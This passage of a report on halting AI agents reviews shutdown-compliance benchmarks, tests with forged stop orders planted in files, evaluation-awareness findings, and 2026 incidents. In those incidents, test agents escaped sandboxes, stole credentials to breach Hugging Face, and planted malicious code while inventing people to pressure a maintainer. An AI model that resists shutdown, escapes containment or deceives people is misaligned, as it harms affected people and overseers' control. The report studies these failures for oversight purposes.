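Unclear authority can't explain all of the disobedience, because 61 per cent of the disobedient responses on SWE-chat came after the agent had confirmed the signature. In one SWE-bench case, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. A person might do the same, and the delay would often be harmless. But the purchasing agent's unfinished work could be the timber order that the manager is trying to prevent.

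The effect of the order's timing fits these explanations. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek disobeyed 1.6 per cent of orders given near the start of a recording and 6.1 per cent of those given near the end, where responses more often claimed that the work was almost done. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, largely because it expressed less suspicion later on.

It is harder to say whether any model was protecting itself. The researchers' list of reasons had no category for self-preservation, so its absence from the results means little, and stated reasons are weak evidence of why a model responded as it did. But in all three sources, models disobeyed least when the task was cancelled, even though cancellation ended the run just as surely as the other orders did. An agent that cared about staying on should have resisted cancellation as much as a scheduled shutdown, whereas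 an agent focused on its task has little left to finish after a cancellation.

Task completion therefore seems the better explanation for most of the signed-order cases, though doubts about authority add a good deal on Terminal-Bench. This is consistent with the earlier theory that an agent avoids being stopped because it can't finish its task while it is off. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Clearer instructions can tell an agent that an unfinished job is acceptable, but they would be less likely to help with an agent that had acquired a goal of its own in training. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals supplied in a prompt, and they expect that agents with misaligned goals might resist more.

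### Obeying a stop order from the wrong person

An agent that halts whenever it reads the word "stop" is also a problem, because people other than its overseers can write to it. Perez notes that the escalator's stop button carries the same risk, since pressing it needlessly can injure riders. A supplier's price list could contain a line saying that a human overseer has ordered an emergency halt. If the purchasing agent obeyed it, buying would stop even though no one at the furniture maker had decided to stop it.

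In a similar test, Biyani and colleagues hid the overseer's order to stop in files and query results that an agent read during Terminal-Bench tasks, 32 times for each model. The agent had no way to verify the order, so the right response was to keep working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 26 times, Grok 4.6 15 times, GPT-5.6-Sol 12 times, Kimi and DeepSeek five times each, Fable 5 once and Qwen never.

Qwen and Fable 5 look best here, but they were among the models most likely to disobey genuine orders in plain text. Gemini obeyed almost all genuine orders but was the easiest to fool. Only DeepSeek kept both kinds of error fairly low, though 32 attempts per model is a small sample. The overseer's order was also the most effective of the six when it was genuine, so an operator can't solve the problem by copying the wording that works best, because an attacker could use it too.

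Signatures can guard against forged shutdown orders, since a supplier who can write to the agent can't sign as its operator. In ShutdownMod, the signature covers the full text of the order, the task it applies to and the time of issue, which should prevent someone from reusing an old order against a different task. The check runs outside the agent's working environment, so a file doesn't pass just because it is labelled as verified. However, every completed check in the two benchmarks confirmed the order, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would ignore a forged order after its signature failed.

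An operator with a gateway can avoid relying on the model's judgement, because nothing the model reads in an email or a price list can shut off its tools at the gateway. The agent might still believe a forged stop order and stop working, which would delay some orders. An employee could notice this from the log, which would show no activity and no stop order. A furniture maker can tolerate a delay, but for an agent that manages electricity or water, a false stop could be as dangerous as a missed one.

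### Behaviour before anyone gives the order

Another kind of test measures whether the prospect of shutdown leads an agent to misbehave. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed 21 agents in simulated workplaces and gave each a role, tools, and recent messages between staff. The messages contained facts that might tempt an agent into a harmful act, but nobody asked for one, and each situation had at least one safe option. In one example, a hospital's AI system falls behind on patient summaries while ambulances arrive, and sends the records to an outside service to save time.

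The agents took a harmful action 15.8 per cent of the time in scenarios that gave them a motive to resist shutdown or restrictions, compared with an average of 20.9 per cent across all motives and 26 per cent in scenarios that tempted them to take shortcuts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rate is lower for shutdown because developers have focused on it in safety training.

The 15.8 per cent is much lower than the rates for the three models that resisted in the maths experiment and higher than most of those in ShutdownMod, but it measures harmful behaviour rather than refusal to stop. The agents deceived someone, leaked data or did some other harm when they faced the prospect of shutdown or a restriction. An agent could do this and still halt promptly when told to, or behave well until the order arrived and then ignore it, so an operator needs both kinds of test.

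Prompts helped less here than in the shutdown experiments. Instructing one older model, GPT-4.1, to avoid legally or ethically questionable actions lowered its rate of harmful acts only from 20 to 17 per cent. With the instruction, the model avoided some harmful acts but committed others in scenarios where it had previously behaved well. Most of the 21 agents ran on models that are now at least a generation old. Another AI model judged the results, although human reviewers agreed with it about the harmful acts in 95 per cent of a sample of 60.

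### Models that suspect a test

All these results would be misleading if models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Chen and colleagues checked this by telling GPT-4.1 that its situation was either real or simulated. It took harmful actions in 21.25 per cent of the supposedly real cases and 18.75 per cent of the simulated ones. The difference, ten scenarios in 400, could be due to chance.

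Newer models suspect they are being tested even without prompting. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The figure rose sharply in scenarios about shutdown resistance. The current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voice such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

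Using recordings of real work may make a test harder for a model to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Transcripts from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench scored about 0.95 or higher. Those from SWE-chat, which contains recordings of real work, scored 0.43 before the stop order and 0.79 after it, compared with 0.81 for a collection of genuine transcripts. The stop order therefore made the transcripts look more like tests, but no more so than much ordinary use. These scores don't establish what the tested models thought, and a model could also recognise the test from its unusual instructions about signatures and keys.

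*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the setting is artificial. The paper examines a security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. In replays, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

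Good results in shutdown tests deserve more caution than bad ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. If an agent ignores a stop order in a drill, its operator knows that it can fail to stop, but a drill with no failures is only weak evidence that it will stop reliably.

### Updates and backup models

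A company that rents a model doesn't control when the model changes. Anthropic released Fable 5, the version in ShutdownMod, on 9 June 2026. Two newer versions had followed by 9 November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared. Fable 5's results may not apply to the newer versions.

Other behaviour has changed a great deal between versions. Help Net Security reports that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. This was not a shutdown test, and the behaviour improved with each version. But changes this large make measurements of an earlier version a poor basis for trusting a later one, and a future update could just as well make things worse.

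The model can also change during a job. When Fable 5.2's safeguards block a cybersecurity or biology request, Anthropic answers it with an older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The furniture maker's own agent program does something similar when it switches from company A to company B. If A supplied GPT-5.6-Sol and B supplied Qwen, one timeout would raise the rate of disobeying signed orders on Terminal-Bench from 0.3 to 11.7 per cent, without any change to the prompt or the stop procedure.

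Whether a model accepts being shut down depends as much on its prompt as on its version. Fable 5's results on Terminal-Bench differed by 23 percentage points depending on whether its instructions named a trusted operator and offered a signature check. An operator that shortens the prompt to save money could remove the sentences that made the agent stop.

The furniture maker could therefore keep recordings of its agent's normal work, insert its actual stop order at various points, and repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt or the provider changes the model. It should test the backup model in the same way before allowing a switch. Fifty tests are too few to find a rare failure reliably. A model that ignores one order in a hundred would pass 50 independent tests about 60 per cent of the time. Running 300 tests would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one failure. The recordings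 should come from different jobs, since repeating one job reveals little about the others.

The wording of the shutdown order is also worth testing. Telling the model that the task is cancelled and that unfinished work should stay unfinished is probably safer than mentioning a shrinking budget. The gateway can then refuse any model version that hasn't passed the tests, if the provider identifies which version produced each response.

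## What happened when AI systems were stopped in 2026?

Organisations halted advanced AI systems in three well-documented cases in June and July 2026. None of the halts depended on a model agreeing to stop. Anthropic withdrew two models because of a US government order. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shut out agents that turned out to be OpenAI's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ended a set of tests after agents began targeting real people.

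### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. According to Perez, it was the same model as Mythos 5, but with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5, which had some of its safeguards lifted.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, were stress-testing Fable 5 that week, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026). Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Amazon then told US officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards.

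Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade the company to pull the model. An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and wouldn't explain the threat. Fable 5 was still running when the deadline passed. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the call. Much of the delay probably arose because Anthropic disagreed with the order and had reason to wait for it in writing.

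Only Anthropic could carry out the government's order, which covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. A customer would face the same problem on one of the platforms that can stop all of the customer's agents but not just one.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. Anthropic argued against recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people on these grounds, because the same standard applied across the industry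 would halt nearly all new releases. The company had a commercial interest in this argument, and the government published no evidence that could be used to check it.

Software that called Fable 5 began to receive "404" errors, meaning the requested item couldn't be found. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* advised developers to switch to Anthropic's older models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, which remained available through every gateway. It also told them to name the exact model in their requests, so that an automatic fallback wouldn't send work to one they hadn't budgeted for. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for all its customers, so companies that had bought access through a cloud reseller presumably lost it too. For those companies, a useful backup would have been a different model rather than another reseller of Fable 5.

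The withdrawal cut off access to the model, so an agent with a fallback, like the furniture maker's, could have continued with another company's model. An agent without a fallback would have stopped at its next model call, possibly halfway through a task. This didn't matter for the government's purpose of removing access to a capability, but operators still had to deal with any tasks their agents had left unfinished.

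Access returned in stages. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fable 5, then offline for 15 days, would soon return. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported its global return on 1 July, by which time the interruption had lasted about 19 days. After the withdrawal, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let companies cut off fewer users next time, but companies would have to collect nationality data.

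### Hugging Face shuts out agents it can't identify

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment through flaws in a shared software service, then used leaked credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. They first extracted data from one of its working servers early on Saturday 11 July. The last action that Hugging Face could recover was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents therefore had access for about two and a half days.

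According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through software that uses a language model to sort security signals. Its staff closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. They stopped the agents at the service the agents were using, much as the bank could refuse the purchasing agent's credential. They didn't need to know who ran the agents to do this, and the company still didn't know which model was behind them when it published the disclosure on 16 July. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches an employee within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

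Hugging Face may have been only partly responsible for ending the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined OpenAI's records on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 700 agents had taken part, but that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply as a result. The attack was therefore already shrinking before the halt, but the halt was still useful because the remaining agents copied some of the company's source code on 13 July.

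Hugging Face also had trouble using commercial models to investigate the attack. Their safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own servers, and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days. It recommends having such a model ready before an incident. An operator that plans to investigate a runaway agent with a rented model should at least test whether the provider will allow it.

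Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems but couldn't stop them running. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's internal networks and gained administrator access to a group of research servers.

### How OpenAI found and stopped its agents

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking test, ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, the employees on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

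On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI took it offline the next day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, which were sensible steps for a halt. It then repaired the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July through a different route. The leaders handling the outage hadn't understood why the message board mattered, so they restarted the tests without dealing with the behaviour that had caused the outage.

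On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a separate alert about unusual credential use prompted OpenAI to investigate its test agents. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion, and that its records contained the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents four days after the disclosure and a week after the intrusion ended.

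The match came from comparing two companies' records. An operator could make this quicker for an ordinary agent by putting a contact name and phone number in the agent's emails and orders, so that a supplier who notices something odd knows whom to call. An agent that has escaped its operator's control might leave these details out.

Stopping the agents took OpenAI several more steps:

| Date | What OpenAI halted |
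|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Active ExploitGym runs, six groups of programs the agents had started, 311 storage areas used as message boards and 22 administrator accounts the agents had created |
| 20 July | All further ExploitGym runs, and outgoing network access for research agents |
| By 23 July | All reported work using the research model's family; access to the files that contain those models |
| 25 July | Training and use of the research model that had driven the attack, and of models derived from it |
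| 29 July | One more version from the same family, which the earlier shutdown had missed |

OpenAI stopped the test runs quickly but took ten days from the alert to find the last version of the model. That version was little used, so it may have posed little danger, but the delay shows how hard it is to list everything that needs to be stopped, even within one company.

The agents also kept working while staff investigated. Nearly five hours after the alert on 19 July, one agent created a new administrator account. Others had read credentials belonging to the security monitoring tool, so the tool could have failed along with the systems it monitored, just as a shared failure can disable two stop paths at once.

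Stopping a run did not remove what its agents had left in storage. On 19 July, agents using another OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read, and used them to regain administrator access. This did not require any program from the earlier runs to still be running. The purchasing agent could create a similar risk by writing a supplier's password into its memory, where its replacement would find it. OpenAI's agents had also left material on other companies' systems. On 28 July, in an update to its first public account, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used accounts on four outside services, one to store data and another to relay traffic.

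### OpenAI's emergency shutdown process

The new process depends on monitors that read a model's written reasoning along with its actions. When a monitor detects something worrying, the system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page security staff and researchers at any hour, and responders can end the run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

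Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. In June, the people who received an alert decided they didn't need to stop the run, so it continued. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is developing software to find and halt every test of a given kind across the company, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. For severe problems, it eventually wants a shutdown process that needs no human decision.

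OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the monitors' success on records of that incident is weaker evidence that they would catch one that unfolds differently. Monitors also help only where they run, and OpenAI already had them on many training runs and most of its internal programming agents, but not on the tests in which the attack began.

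Agents like these can do a lot in thirty minutes. On 11 July, working credentials appeared on their message board only 26 minutes after they first succeeded in extracting data from a Hugging Face server. To prevent this kind of harm, the process would have to catch agents earlier, such as when they first reached the internet. An automatic pause could help with the most serious alerts. It would also cause some false halts, but these matter less for a test than for a service with customers.

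### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI compared how well seven models could solve hacking challenges on two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the model providers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6-Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it.

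The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Nobody was monitoring the tests in real time, so the agent might have gone unnoticed for longer if it had not used Tor.

The test team then began reading the agent's records within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. It also cut off internal access to the most capable models. AISI ran the tests on machines it controlled, so it didn't need to ask a model provider or cloud company to act. Stopping everything also meant losing only unfinished tests. The furniture maker would be more reluctant to halt all its agents over one alert if doing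 so meant running out of timber.

AISI could end the runs alone but needed GitHub's help to deal with their effects. AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left on the site and notified the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other people affected, since some agents had sent messages and files directly to strangers. One agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and followed them. Ending the first agent's run wouldn't have prevented this, just as stopping OpenAI's agents didn't remove the keys they had left in storage.

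AISI found no resulting harm, partly because people outside AISI were careful. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. The code and the requests to approve it had already reached real people before AISI knew there was something to stop. Working out the full extent of what had happened took longer than the halt, because staff spent hours and then days going through all 122 runs.

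AISI now plans to monitor tests as they run and block actions outside their scope. It will also require staff to justify giving agents internet access. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for older models, and acknowledges that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

### Where the time went

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's agents | AISI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
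| Who noticed | Amazon's researchers | Hugging Face, then OpenAI separately | AISI's security team |
| Who could act | Anthropic, under government order | Hugging Face on its own systems; OpenAI on the agents | AISI |
| Where the halt was made | Access to the models | Hugging Face's servers and credentials; later OpenAI's test runs, network and models | Test runs and their machines |
| Time before anyone acted | Three days from public release | About two and a half days inside Hugging Face; 11 days from renewed internet access to OpenAI's alert | About three days |
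| Time to halt | Nine hours from the call, under five from the written order | Test runs stopped by 20 July, a day after the alert; last model version on 29 July | Within an hour of the alert |
| What remained | Customers' agents and unfinished work | Stolen credentials, stored keys, files at other companies | Accounts, code and messages |

AISI's agents were active for about 72 hours before the alert, and halting them took at most another hour. Noticing the problem in half the time would have stopped them about a day and a half sooner, while halting them twice as fast would have saved at most 30 minutes. A lease wouldn't have shortened the 72 hours, but a short list of permitted websites could have blocked some of the activity before anyone noticed it.

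The withdrawal of Fable 5 fits this pattern less well. Amazon found the jailbreak within days of the model's release, and agreeing what to do and then restoring access took most of the time. OpenAI's case is mixed, because staff saw signs of trouble in May and June but didn't recognise their importance. Better monitoring would have helped only if it had also changed how people judged what they saw.

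These timings come mostly from organisations describing their own conduct. Wijk and colleagues had access to OpenAI's records, but their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its plans for preventing a repeat. Anthropic and the government gave different accounts of the hours before the order. The timings are good enough to distinguish hours from days, but not to compare how well the organisations performed.

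### Perez's record of 1,213 incidents

Three prominent cases are a poor guide to how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, so Perez examined about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. Nobody stopped the system in about 970 of them (roughly 80 per cent).

When a system could have been stopped but wasn't, Perez looked at whether legal authority or technical capacity was missing. The missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. For example, if an automated system wrongly refuses people benefits, its owner may be able to switch it off while nobody affected has the power to make the owner do so. The operator of an agent spread across several companies may have every right to stop it but be unable to reach all its parts.

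Two language models from different AI companies independently classified the incidents, following rules that Perez had fixed in advance. Setting the rules first made it harder to adjust the categories to suit the results, and disagreements between the models can expose some mistakes. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between coders whose errors are unrelated.

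When nobody stopped a system, the models also had to judge whether someone could have. This is harder than recording whether a stop happened, and a short news report may give little evidence for the judgement. The finding about what was missing is therefore less reliable than the 80 per cent figure.

Moderate errors would probably not change that figure much. If the models missed one real stop in five and never recorded a false one, the true share of incidents with a stop would be 25 per cent instead of 20. Even if all the incidents that Perez excluded had ended in a stop, about 69 per cent of the original 1,400 would still have had none.

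The record probably understates how often people stop AI systems successfully, because a system that its operator halts before it does any damage is unlikely to appear in a collection of harmful incidents. In many of the incidents that do appear, perhaps nobody tried to stop the system, and some harms, such as a single fake image, may leave nothing running to stop. The 80 per cent figure therefore can't be treated as the failure rate of attempts to stop AI systems.

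Perez's two explanations also don't fully account for what happened at OpenAI and AISI. Both organisations had the authority to end their own tests, and AISI had the technical means to do it within an hour. But for three days AISI had no sign that it needed to stop, and OpenAI's staff didn't understand the signs they had. Perez's theory does include this problem, because it treats the evidence needed to justify a stop as separate from the authority and technical means to carry one out.

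## Who may order a stop, and what must providers be able to do?

The furniture maker may stop its purchasing agent whenever it likes, but it has no general right to make company A, cloud C or company D carry out the stop. Whether they must do so depends mostly on the furniture maker's contracts. Similarly, a minister with the legal power to order a halt may have no access to any of the servers involved.

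Perez found no law that obliges the firms sharing a deployment to cooperate in stopping it. Containing the Conficker computer worm after its 2008 outbreak, for example, depended on voluntary help from antivirus companies, domain registries and internet service providers. A participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". An operator is in much the same position with any provider whose contract doesn't mention stopping.

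### What to ask for in a contract

The furniture maker could ask each provider for the following terms.

| Term | What the contract should promise |
|---|---|
| Stop command | A command or staffed phone line that works at any hour, even if the usual console is down |
| Time to take effect | A maximum time, measured from the order to the system's last action |
| Scope | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs and background jobs stop too, as do tokens derived from a cancelled credential |
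| Confirmation | A list of what has halted and what is still running |
| Logs | Copies that the furniture maker can still read if the provider suspends its account |
| Evidence | A freeze on the queue, memory and server disks, with no automatic deletion |
| Notice | A warning before the provider cuts off service, or an immediate call and a distinct error code if a warning isn't possible |
| Drills | Permission to test the stop, including without warning |

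The need for notice is easy to overlook because it arises when the provider itself decides to stop. After the withdrawal of Fable 5, for example, customers' software received only "404" errors. A distinct code for a deliberate suspension would let the gateway halt the agent and call an employee instead of trying another model. Providers can't promise a warning in every case because they may have to obey a government order or cut off an attacker immediately.

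A small manufacturer probably can't rewrite a large cloud company's standard terms. Even if it could, the compensation for a failure to stop the agent would commonly be a credit against its bill. If cloud C took an hour to carry out a stop command, the agent could place 600 orders in that time, and a credit would hardly cover the cost of the timber. The furniture maker would do better to negotiate with its bank and main suppliers, which can refuse the agent's instructions directly, and to choose its other providers partly for the stop functions they already offer. Governments are customers with more bargaining power. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Oregon's governor ordered new safeguards for AI procurement in September 2026, including consideration of a kill switch for certain systems.

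The contracts should also say that a supplier may block the agent, which could avoid a dispute over the supplier's right to do so. Perez expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from older American cases about automated data collection. In one, LinkedIn blocked a company called hiQ from copying its pages, and more than five years passed before a court upheld LinkedIn's contractual restrictions.

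### Seven binding rules out of forty

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping.

| Instrument | Who can or must act | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies for a running system; public authorities for its place on the market | A high-risk system, or the availability of a system or model |
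| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The company, at the request of any central government agency | The system, in an emergency |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister, after an investigation | A violation of the law, which may mean ending a service |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers and providers; state agencies | The system, after a serious incident |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | The provider; regulators | Illegal content; the service |
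| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | The provider; regulators | The service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The company that licensed out the system | One licensee's use, if the licensee has removed the system's ability to label its output |

Among the AI laws surveyed, only the EU Act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law directly address halting a system that is already running. The survey doesn't cover every country, and it leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, so there are other legal powers that can stop an AI system.

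No instrument in force covers the servers, processors or power supply that a deployment runs on. None provides for halting a system at several sites together or sets the order for doing so. A regulator that stopped company A's model would therefore do only part of what the furniture maker needs, and would have no AI-specific power to make cloud C do the rest.

### The European Union, Korea and Vietnam

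The EU AI Act uses "provider" for the company that develops an AI system or puts its name on it, and "deployer" for what this report calls the operator. Under article 14(4)(e), the provider of a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing the system to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state or allow any public authority to use the stop procedure.

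Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk even when used according to its instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. The deployer must judge this without being able to inspect the model, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

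Neither duty applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, the rules probably won't cover the purchasing agent, because the high-risk categories include hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but not routine timber buying.

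Since 2 August 2026, Article 93(1)(c) has let the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use this power to remove company A's model from the European market, but that wouldn't stop the agent program.

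The Act can also give duties to a company that is poorly placed to carry them out. A business that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider of that system. The original company must give the new provider information and reasonable technical access, but mainly to help it show that the system complies with the Act. If the furniture maker did this with a hiring tool, it could become responsible for a stop button on software that another company still runs. Article 25(4) requires a high-risk system's provider to have written agreements with its suppliers, but doesn't specify what each party must do for the other during a stop.

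Korea's 2020 emergency-shutdown article is more direct. The head of any central government agency may request a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company that never built one might argue that it has good cause not to comply. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no institution dedicated to using it.

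Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, divides responsibilities more completely than the other national laws that Perez examined. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Operators must record and report the incident and help resolve it. State agencies can require a suspension or recall when necessary. Systems that were already running have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, but the state can suspend one sooner if it finds a risk of serious harm.

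### Is authority or capability missing?

A law can give someone the power to order a stop, require companies to be able to carry one out, or both. Perez's incident record gives some indication of which matters more. Of the 241 incidents in which something stopped the system, a company's own decision did so in 76, a government agency's order in 58, a court order in 41, a platform or cloud provider in 34, and a technical cutoff inside the system in only 32.

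This suggests that institutions with the authority to act are important. For autonomous systems, though, 35 incidents had no stop even though one would have been possible, and in 30 of them the technical means were missing. A government order would have achieved little in those 30 cases because nobody had built a way to carry it out. Only six of the 30 involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots, so they provide little evidence about systems like the purchasing agent.

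### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, focused on developers' ability to shut models down. It covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. It would have required developers to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every modified version under their control. They would also have had to state in advance under what conditions they would do so, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

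The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to plan for customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator would have had to be able to promptly shut down all the resources such a customer used to train or run its models. This requirement would have covered the model's servers, which no law in force does. It would not have helped the furniture maker with cloud C, because a purchasing agent uses far too little computing power to qualify.

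### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would require companies to be able to stop their AI systems and would let the government order them to do so. It would apply only if the computing power used to develop the system cost more than $100 million at market prices and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The company must also operate the system, or one that incorporates it, and offer it to others. The Act might cover Company A, but it would not cover the furniture maker.

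Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The department could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

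- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify customers as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then have to verify. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

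Only the second kind of incident has to reach a minimum level of harm before it must be reported. In tests, current models ignore a small share of stop orders. If a deployed agent that keeps working after such an order counts as interfering with a lawful instruction, a large provider could have to report thousands of incidents, each within 15 days. The department's rules would have to set a sensible limit on which of these failures must be reported.

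The bill also fits the events of 2026 less well than its sponsors suggest. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as an answer to both the Hugging Face attack and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, and *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the attack began inside a test, with an unreleased model. The Anthropic order concerned a way around a model's safeguards, which would probably not count as an incident that had already occurred.

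On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January.

### Other proposals

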